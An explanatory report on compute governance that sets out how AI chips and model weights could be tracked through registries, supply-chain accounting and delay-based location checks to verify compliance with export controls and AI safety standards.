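# Tracking AI chips and model weights to verify compliance with AI safety standards

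## What tracking chips and weights is meant to verify

Tracking AI chips and model weights is a proposed way to check whether AI developers follow safety rules. Every advanced AI system needs specialised chips to do its calculations and weights, the files of numbers that hold what it has learned, and a government or an international body would track both. Researchers consider the idea part of "compute governance", where "compute" means computing power. Some chip tracking already exists, mostly to support the restrictions the United States has placed since 2022 on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China.

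### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of simple calculations that AI requires, many of them at the same time. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the American company Nvidia. Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", after one of these GPUs, the H100. Developers install thousands of AI chips in data centres and wire them together so that they work as a single machine.

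The model that runs on the chips is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, the chips process a stretch of text, compute the model's prediction of the next word, compare it with the actual word, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction. They then adjust all the weights accordingly and go on to the next stretch. After trillions of words, these small adjustments produce a model that can write and program. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights to make the model more useful, and the developer ends up with a file containing their final values.

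Running the model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights unchanged. The chips load the file, take in a question, and compute an answer by multiplying and adding. Anyone with the file and enough chips can do this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) puts a single copy of a large model at perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Inference still uses a lot of computing power in total, because millions of people use these models. Company estimates from the early 2020s put inference at between 60% (Google) and 90% (Amazon's cloud business) of machine-learning work.

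The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that 40% of the capacity does useful work. The cluster then delivers

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

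At that rate it passes 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, after 29 days. It needs 289 days to pass 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A developer with 100,000 such chips would reach the higher threshold in 29 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of even the smaller cluster at about 10 megawatts.

### From a chip to a safety standard

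A safety rule concerns a model and the people who build it, so the case for tracking chips depends on being able to link the chips to both through a series of inferences. Inspectors locate the chips, establish who owns them, obtain and check the owner's declaration of how they are used, identify the resulting model, and examine that model and its developer against a standard.

A government that knows where chips are can tell whose law applies to them, and it can use the number of chips in one place to calculate the maximum amount of training that could happen there. But this information doesn't show whether the chips are being used safely. The same 10,000 H100s could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model with dangerous skills, and careful and reckless developers buy the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues similarly point out that finding an AI data centre by satellite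 does not identify the models inside it, and that most data centres run other work alongside AI.

Knowing who owns a chip identifies someone who can answer questions and bear a penalty. Ownership is also easier to establish at present than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounts for 15% of the chips. Most AI developers rent their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, though, so a list of owners would often name the cloud provider and not the developer using the chips. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, suggests that data centres should run "know your customer" checks, as banks do.

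The essay also proposes that developers register large training runs in advance, stating what they intend to train, what safety measures they will use and which tests they will run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check these declarations, called compute accounting. The data centre logs what its chips do, and a verifier confirms the log and works out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden run. On the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, and 10,000 chips supply nearly 88 million in a year. An owner who failed to account for 8% of those hours could have used them for the whole run.

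Even if the accounts balance, they show only that a developer trained something of a certain size. The developer could still submit a safe model for testing and release a different one. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat verifying that a model evaluation is authentic as a separate problem. They suggest using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor that runs only code both sides have approved. It could confirm that the weights being tested match those from training or in public use, without giving the weights to the examiner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to withstand a well-funded state that wanted to cheat.

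Only the standard concerns safety itself. The Asterisk essay says, "A compute governance regime is only as good as the standards it enforces". Its candidate standards include tests of whether a model can help terrorists build weapons, a cap on how much larger each model may be than the last one shown to be safe, and cybersecurity requirements for the developer and the data centre. Scher and Thiergart thought that an ideal agreement might make frontier development conditional on an approved "safety case", a reasoned argument that a given system is safe. In 2024 they judged the field's understanding too undeveloped for that, so they used the size of the training run as a stand-in.

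### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

That stand-in is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation or chip capacity above which a rule applies. A rule can instead apply above a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability shown by tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties particular safety measures to particular abilities.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, because a developer can forecast it before training starts and measure it easily. Heim and Koessler (2024) also discuss this role for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Koessler and colleagues would then use a model's capabilities to trigger extra safety measures, since capabilities are a better guide than compute to the harm a model might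 cause. In principle, a regulator would limit the risk directly, as American aviation rules do when they hold certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk far too unreliable for that.

Compute is a poor proxy. Algorithms improve, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. Adjustments made after training can change what a model does and take little compute. The right threshold also depends on the subject. The 2023 executive order set its general threshold at 10²⁶ operations but used 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The 10,000-chip cluster would pass that lower threshold in seven hours.

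Reliable records of chips and the hours they ran can show directly that a developer stayed under a compute threshold, but not that a model falls below a capability threshold. For a capability threshold, an examiner can use the records only to decide which developers to visit, and must still test the models.

### Why chips are easier to follow than weights

Chips are physical objects, and a chip doing one user's work is not available to another. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing computing hardware because large clusters are hard to hide, whoever holds the chips can deny others access, chips can be counted and their speeds measured, and very few companies make them. Chips are also expensive. The Asterisk essay puts the price of Nvidia's leading chips of the time at $10,000 to $40,000 each, so 10,000 of them would cost at least $100 million. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips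 to searching for data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It plans to build at least 60 standard machines in 2026, according to The Decoder. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses such machines to make the part of the chip that does the arithmetic, and accounts for roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip production, according to Epoch AI. For frontier AI, that part needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it to supply data, and TSMC also dominates the packaging process that joins the two. The memory comes almost entirely from three companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had half the market, Samsung a third and Micron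 just under a fifth, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are better places in this chain to count than silicon wafers, because they go overwhelmingly into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of such memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced silicon. Somebody counting wafers would mostly be counting other products or other customers' orders.

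China is the weak spot because foreign inspectors could count high-bandwidth memory at its factories only with Beijing's consent. In late November 2026, no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume, but the electronics company Huawei was shipping its own, from an unnamed source (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). A month earlier, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess 2026) reported that CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory chips, planned to begin production even though its yields had reached only 20% to 30%.

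Weights have almost none of the properties that make chips trackable. Copying the file takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and the copy will run on a few dozen chips anywhere. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models low on both detectability and quantifiability. They rate them high on concentration, since only tens of organisations work at the frontier, which suggests that weights are best controlled before a copy leaves its developer. Precedents for recalling information are discouraging. For example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

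### Denying chips and verifying safety

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technology may leave a country, and who may receive them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for most commercial items, including AI chips. Some exports need a government licence, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (BIS, 2020). The end user is the party that finally uses the item, as opposed to the dealers who handle it on the way. The distinction matters for AI chips because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user, as a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

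American export rules also apply after goods leave the country. Shipping a controlled item from one foreign country to another is a re-export and can require a separate licence, and the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency, warns that foreign buyers may not resell controlled items without authorisation. The rules also cover some foreign-made products. BIS's *What is a reexport?* lists goods in which controlled American content exceeds 25% of the value (10% for some destinations) and certain products of American technology. Without this coverage, export controls would do little to restrict chips that American companies design and foreign factories make.

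Chip tracking for export control aims to deny chips to a rival, and tracking the early part of the supply chain is nearly enough for that. A chip in a forbidden country or with a forbidden buyer breaks the rule regardless of what it computes or whether the models it trains are safe. Verifying compliance with safety rules, by contrast, starts with lawful owners, because the companies that train the most powerful models mostly hold their chips legally. A chip that an American developer buys and uses in the United States is never exported.

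Today's measures were designed to deny access to AI computing power. The controls of October 2022 were meant to keep the most capable AI chips, and the means of making them, from China. The latest addition, which took effect on 19 November 2026, extends licensing to foreign data centres that rent significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop buyers from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The same rule adds licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but largely exempts end users with American headquarters in return for reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That exemption is sensible when the goal is to deny access, but a safety regime would have to begin with several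 of the exempted companies.

The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating in November 2026, follows the same logic. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text that would require exported chips to carry a mechanism for verifying whether each "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". A chip that stayed with its approved buyer would pass, whatever the buyer trained on it. The 2023 executive order came closer to safety verification because it required American developers to report large training runs, large clusters and the results of their safety tests.

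Export controls can make verification easier by keeping advanced chips in fewer countries, which Scher and Thiergart point out reduces the number of governments that would need to join an agreement. But the controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues note the concern that this will make the supply chain less concentrated, and so harder to track, as well as the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before 2022.

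## How a registry of AI chips would work

A chip registry would record which AI chips exist, who holds each one, where it is and when it changes hands. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no such central record, only public estimates that were "often very uncertain". Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for an international agreement on AI and found that seven included a registry of chip locations. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), describes a custody database that would hold much the same information.

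### From wafer to scrap

An Nvidia GPU begins at TSMC as a die, one of dozens of rectangles of silicon on a wafer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes starting each chip's record at this stage because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or finer. Inspectors could film the key machines around the clock and count the wafers that leave. Other plants then cut up the wafers and package the dies with their memory. Each holder would sign for what it receives, and the most recent holder would be responsible for anything that went missing.

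The chip also needs an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. A serial number on the casing is too easy to fake. To check the chip's identity, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer gave the registry. Each H100 already has such a key, but anyone who managed to extract it could make another device pass as that chip.

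Some dies don't work, so the manufacturer can give a final count only after packaging and testing. Nvidia would then create an entry for each chip, giving its identifier, model, performance and date of manufacture. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have auditors compare these reports with the factory's own output logs. Auditors could also check the count against deliveries of high-bandwidth memory, since each model of chip uses a fixed amount. They would also need proof that the plant had destroyed its rejects, because otherwise it could report working chips as defective.

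Nvidia often sells the chip first to a server manufacturer. At this and every later sale, the seller would report the chip's identifier, the buyer, the date and the destination, and the buyer would confirm receipt. Without that confirmation, a seller could name any buyer. Invoices, shipping papers and customs records would support each entry. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is stricter and would require governments to give an international technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even inside one country. For a transfer across a border, both governments would also have to agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt.

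A large share of the world's AI chips has been sold but is not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six. So between a fifth and two-fifths of the computing power sold was still in server factories, warehouses and unfinished data centres.

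When a chip reaches a data centre, the operator would register its owner and location. The owner would then report any later moves or sales to the registry. Inspectors would visit to check that a random sample of the registered chips was there, perhaps with help from remote location checks. Since most AI developers rent their chips, the registry would also need to list the tenants.

When a chip fails or becomes obsolete, its owner would report this and hand the chip to the manufacturer or a recycler, who would read its identifier, if possible, and certify its destruction. Owners might be tempted to falsify these reports, because inspectors would no longer check for chips listed as destroyed. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate any owner who reports losing or destroying a large number of chips. False reports of a few chips at a time would be harder to detect. An owner of 100,000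 chips who overstated the yearly failure rate by one percentage point would gain 1,000 unlisted chips a year.

### Who would keep the record

The proposals differ on who should run a registry. Shavit uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states, as a model. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined an American registry in a report written before the 2024 US election.

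| Design | Who would run it | Chips covered | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Specialised data-centre chips, with an exemption for the few that individuals buy | International |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips from two or three American vendors | National, with an option to require reports from foreign companies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international technical body | Chips above a performance level that governments would agree | International, with national enforcement |
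| Scher and Thiergart | A central regulator, with international inspectors | Chips that meet the US export-control definition of an advanced chip | International, starting from each country's own declarations |

An American registry would be the quickest to set up. Convergence Analysis put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95%, so BIS would need to deal with only a handful of companies, and US arms-export rules already provide a precedent for registering manufacturers and reporting transfers. Sales between foreign companies would be harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for making both companies report the sale. The government would have to expand its export rules on foreign-made goods and threaten to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object. It also thought BIS would need more money from Congress to enforce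 a registry.

This design suits export control better than safety. It reaches so few companies because most other chip designers keep their chips and rent out access to them. A regulator worried about smuggling can reasonably ignore chips that never leave their maker, but one checking on frontier developers can't, because Google is both a frontier developer and one of these designers, and Anthropic rents computing from it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's custom chips alone amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total. The record-keeping clause of the Chip Security Act has a similar gap because it concerns exported chips. A simple remedy is to require designers to register the chips they keep as well as the ones they sell.

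Al Ramiah and colleagues propose two sets of records. Chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to a supply registry, while a separate database would track each finished chip by serial number. A regulator could then check the factories' totals against the entries that later holders had confirmed. Keeping both sets of records would also put a lot of commercially sensitive information in one place. The international body would flag suspicious patterns but have no power to punish anyone. National authorities could then seize unregistered chips at the border or deny their owners firmware updates.

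A registry could also begin as an export-control measure and develop into a treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies first give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identifier and log its transfers, to keep chips from unauthorised buyers. They would then add custody rules and random audits, and later require security features on the chips. The last step is a treaty whose members promise not to use these chips for excessively risky training runs. This sequence seems politically easier than starting with the treaty, provided the early registry covers domestic chips as well as exports.

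### The mass balance

However carefully a registry follows the chips it lists, it also needs a way to reveal chips that are missing from the list. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with uranium and plutonium. For each plant and accounting period, the IAEA takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock actually present at the end. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for". For the world's AI chips, the equivalent is

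chips made − chips registered − chips retired = chips unaccounted for.

Nobody has the data to do this properly, but Epoch AI's ownership estimates allow a trial run. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use the figures, describe them as numbers of chips. They are in fact H100-equivalents, and the difference can be large: Epoch AI counts 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, sold in early 2022, as only 46,554 H100-equivalents. Treating "sold" as "made" and "traced to an owning company" as "registered", the balance at the end of 2025 is

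20.2 million − 15.7 million − 0 = 4.5 million.

The zero is there because Epoch AI adds up sales and makes no general deduction for chips that have since failed or been scrapped. Seven companies own the 15.7 million. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 14.3 million, or 71% of all the chips it counts. The cloud company CoreWeave has roughly 850,000, and Elon Musk's xAI has 550,000. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to everyone else, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, data centres sponsored by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories.

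The IAEA judges discrepancies against a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. A similar yardstick for chips would be the number needed for a forbidden training run. About 8,000 H100s, working at 40% of capacity, can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The unexplained 4.5 million H100-equivalents are about 560 times that number. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of them, leaving on the order of a million, about 125 times the yardstick. They treat that remainder as a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

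A deeper flaw in the calculation is that its terms are not independent. A nuclear inspector measures the closing stock at the plant, but Epoch AI has to infer most owners' holdings from Nvidia's revenue, analysts' estimates of who its customers are, and those customers' capital spending. It assigns whatever remains to "Other" owners. If 10,000 of Microsoft's chips vanished, the balance would not change. Simple mistakes can also cause large errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly, which had inflated both "Other" and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents.

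A real registry should do much better, and in one respect its job is easier than the IAEA's. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in acid, so every measurement carries some error, whereas chips are separate objects with their own numbers. A registry could keep a separate balance for each chip model, and each balance should come to zero. It would also have to count chips from the factory onward. Epoch AI starts at the sale, which leaves out vendors' unsold stock, worth $21 billion at Nvidia alone at the end of 2025. A small loss of chips would also have different consequences from a small loss of plutonium, because a bomb uses up its plutonium, while a hidden cluster can carry out repeated training runs until its chips wear out.

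### Chips the balance would miss

Any registry would open with a large stock of chips that nobody had been tracking. When Shavit wrote in 2023, there were hundreds of thousands of these chips, many without the security features that the scheme needs. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and expects roughly the same growth in 2026, so a registry that opened at the end of 2026 would start with about 60 million H100-equivalents to account for. Further growth would then reduce the old chips' share of the total. If the stock tripled again over the following year, they would make up only a third of it.

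The proposals would require owners to declare existing chips. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to submit a register of their chip clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten record its monitoring threshold as just 16 H100s. Ownership is so concentrated that seven companies could cover more than three-quarters of the total. Scher and Thiergart would look for the rest with sales records, intelligence work and whistleblowers, but concede that this is less reliable than tracking chips from the factory. Shavit accepts that some chips will stay hidden, and these limit how small a training run the system can reliably detect.

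Resale is a different problem because the registry can still balance after chips have gone missing. Suppose a server maker registers 5,000 chips and sells them to a reseller, who secretly passes them to someone else. The registry still shows 5,000 chips with a known holder, and the discrepancy appears only when an inspector asks to see them. Something like this may already have happened. Epoch AI cites an allegation that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. On its assumption that none came from the largest customers, those chips would make up 9% to 48% of the 3.36 million under "Other".

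Shavit's rule that the most recent holder is responsible gives each intermediary a reason to get the next one's signature. The rule works only if the holder fears a penalty, and a shell company with no other business may not. Advance notice of transfers, as in the draft treaty, would let inspectors check the buyer before the chips move.

False entries are easier to catch than one might expect. Imagine a registry of 20.2 million H100s in which 8,000 are not where their owners claim. If inspectors checked 7,600 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

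1 − (1 − 8,000 ÷ 20,200,000)^7,600 ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors would find it hard to tell missing chips from clerical errors. On average, the sample would turn up three of the missing chips, but if honest errors affected one entry in a thousand, it would also turn up seven or eight of those, and inspectors would have to investigate them all. Sampling also works only on chips that are in the registry, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want surprise audits that compare the registry with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies.

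Shavit leaves out consumer gaming chips such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, partly to keep inspectors away from people's personal computers and partly because these chips exchange data too slowly for efficient large-scale training. The second reason is getting weaker. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate sites needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. Manufacturers may also design chips to fall outside any definition, as Nvidia did when it built the H800 and H20 to fit American export limits. Scher and Thiergart take their definition from those export rules, so a registry based on their plan would need to revise it often. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft treaty would also put export controls on non-AI chips.

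Some manufacturers would be outside the system, and the most important is Huawei. A registry that relied on American vendors would have no record of Huawei's chips being made, so it couldn't show that any were missing. For now, these chips are a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, updated in September 2026, that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. But if Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents, 4% of that would be 400,000, which is fifty times the number needed to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in a year.

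Only the international designs address this. Shavit proposes that countries find each other's new chip factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment, and would require monitoring at every one. The draft treaty would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Both proposals depend on China letting inspectors into its factories or accepting their closure. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically feasible today to track all new AI chips, but they do not address how the United States and China would verify each other's tracking.

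## How a chip's location can be checked

A registry records where each chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. An inspector can visit the data centre. A computer elsewhere can also send the chip a message and time the reply, a method researchers call ping-based, or delay-based, location verification. In the United States, think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) back the idea. CNAS (2025) urged chip designers to add software that would let an owner prove that a controlled chip is not in China.

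### Timing a reply

The method times the signature check that identifies a chip in a registry. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number and records the time. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back, and the server records when it arrives. A valid signature shows which chip replied, and the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be. The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the owner could collect signatures in advance and send them from a computer near the server.

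Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's signature back after 4 ms. If the signals travelled through fibre, the chip is within 400 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics trade, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away and a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so any reply within 19 ms means the chip is outside mainland China. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious verifier could allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100. The 4 ms reply would then place the chip within 600 km of the server,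 still well outside China.

Real replies take longer than this minimum because cables follow indirect routes, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. The server can reduce their effect by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply. An owner who wants to cheat can add delay by holding the reply back, but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

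Delays can therefore only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Kuala Lumpur is about 310 km from Singapore. If a poor connection stretched the reply from a chip there to 30 ms, the reply would not prove that the chip was outside China, and someone would have to investigate. A chip in Shenzhen could not pass as one in Singapore, even if its owner put a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge, because that computer would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 ms for the signature.

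The time a chip spends signing adds to the delay the verifier measures. If each signature took 10 ms, the verifier could conclude only that a chip right beside the server was within 1,000 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but then an owner who found a way to speed up signing could make the chip appear closer than it is, by 100 km for every millisecond cut.

With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. Suppose the chip in Kuala Lumpur replies to a server in Singapore in 5 ms and to one in Bangkok in 13 ms. It must then be within 500 km of Singapore and 1,300 km of Bangkok. The two cities are about 1,430 km apart, so the chip can't be in Singapore itself.

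*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that delay-based methods can currently locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. IAPS still prefers delay-based methods because they are much harder to fool. Anyone can deceive a GPS receiver with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Delay-based methods also probably need no new hardware on the chip, and IAPS thinks a basic software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

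The precision needed depends on geography. A single server in Singapore is easily enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China. But Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so to rule out China, a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city in not much more than 1 ms, including the time taken to sign the response. IAPS therefore considers server placement one of the harder practical problems, and expects the layout to need revision as internet traffic changes.

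### What a quick reply doesn't show

A chip can reply only if it is switched on and connected to the internet, so a missing reply is harder to interpret than a quick one. The chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a crate, or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a later IAPS report, notes that the method provides little information about chips that are being shipped or stored in warehouses. This is a serious gap because so many of the chips sold are not yet running. For offline data centres, the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to the bill's alternative of periodic on-site audits.

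Even so, sorting chips into those that respond and those that don't would be an improvement. "Right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where exported chips end up, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Burga's colleague Tim Fist told Reuters that country-level checks would let the agency separate the chips that smugglers very probably haven't touched from those that warrant further investigation. IAPS also suggests that if a chip has responded in 6 ms for months and then starts taking 40 ms, regulators ask whether someone has moved it, though a change in the data centre's connection could also cause the delay.

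The method also fails if somebody extracts a chip's key, because another device in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip that is running elsewhere. IAPS judges that adversaries with moderate or high technical skill could manipulate the timing method. It expects that adding a central registry would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups.

A possible remedy is to identify each chip by its physical quirks, which act as a hardware fingerprint, instead of by a stored key. Tee and Happel propose this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, and in small-scale tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. Such small tests give little evidence of how the method would perform on a national fleet. If 20 million chips were each checked once, even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 2,000 wrong results.

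A location check also can't identify a chip's user, because the chip would return the same reply whoever was using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion piece from May 2025, gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls.

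Safety verification also requires more of the method than export control does. IAPS distinguishes an "anti-smuggling" problem, showing that a chip is outside certain countries, from a "general" problem, finding out where it is. It says that a solution to the anti-smuggling problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that the general problem still has unresolved issues. An inspector checking whether a developer has declared its data centres accurately has to solve the general problem.

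Some of the difference comes from how a verifier turns time into distance. The 100 km rule sets a maximum distance, so added delay only widens the circle the chip could be in. To pinpoint a chip, the verifier has to use typical internet speeds to estimate how much of the delay is due to distance. The owner can distort this estimate by delaying replies to only some servers. According to IAPS, private fibre-optic lines can also distort it, because they avoid the congestion of the public internet and carry signals faster than the estimate assumes.

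IAPS suggests that regulators could use chip locations for safety by looking for large groups of active chips in one region, which might mean that someone is training a model there. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. But a circle 400 km in radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian state of Johor and part of Sumatra, and 100,000 chips in that area may belong to dozens of unrelated companies. A verifier could locate chips more precisely by putting a trusted server inside the declared data centre. A reply within 0.1 ms would place the chip within 10 km of the server, provided that the chip could sign that fast and the operator could not tamper with the server.

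A regulator would also have to decide what happens to a chip that fails the check. IAPS lists investigation as one response and also mentions "region locking", in which the chip stops working or exchanges data more slowly until its owner can account for it. However, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the text of the American bill rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence.

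### The CSET comparison

In *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the timing method with alternatives to find out which methods would help BIS enforce export controls and what each would cost.

The study covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes three quite different techniques, which the table below lists separately. CSET judged each method by whether its results were, roughly, verifiable (an outsider can confirm them), accurate (precise enough to be useful), secure (hard to falsify) and repeatable (the regulator can check again later).

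| Method | How it works | An obvious way to mislead it | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site and examines chips | Prepare the site before the visit | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | Send them from, and return them to, another place | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Stage or fabricate the footage | No |
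| Inventory management tools | Software keeps a list of the owner's chips | Enter false information | No |
| GPS | The chip works out its position from satellite signals | Imitate the satellites | No |
| Network topology | The verifier infers the position from the networks to which the chip connects | Disguise the connection | No |
| Ping-based verification | A trusted server times the chip's signed reply | Extract the chip's key | Yes |

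Every method that failed did so on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. The pass for ping-based verification seems reasonable despite the weakness of stored keys, because extracting keys from thousands of chips would take far more effort than filming a rack in the wrong building. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which only two methods currently do.

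The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what physical inspections and ping-based verification would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Ping-based verification detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This is strong support for the ranking because it doesn't depend on a single guess about smuggling or the price of an inspection. However, the simulations could only include the kinds of evasion that the researchers thought of.

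A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why visits do so badly. In this example, 500 foreign data centres are each supposed to hold 2,000 chips, but the owners of five have secretly sold all of theirs. If a visit costs $10,000, inspectors can visit 100 randomly chosen sites for $1 million. On average they will find one of the five empty sites, at a cost of $500 per missing chip. A timing system would cost the same $1 million, using the upper end of the IAPS estimate. All five empty sites would fail to respond, and confirming that their chips were gone would take five visits, or another $50,000. The total would be $105 per missing chip, or $155 if 50 sites that still had their chips also failed to respond and needed visits.

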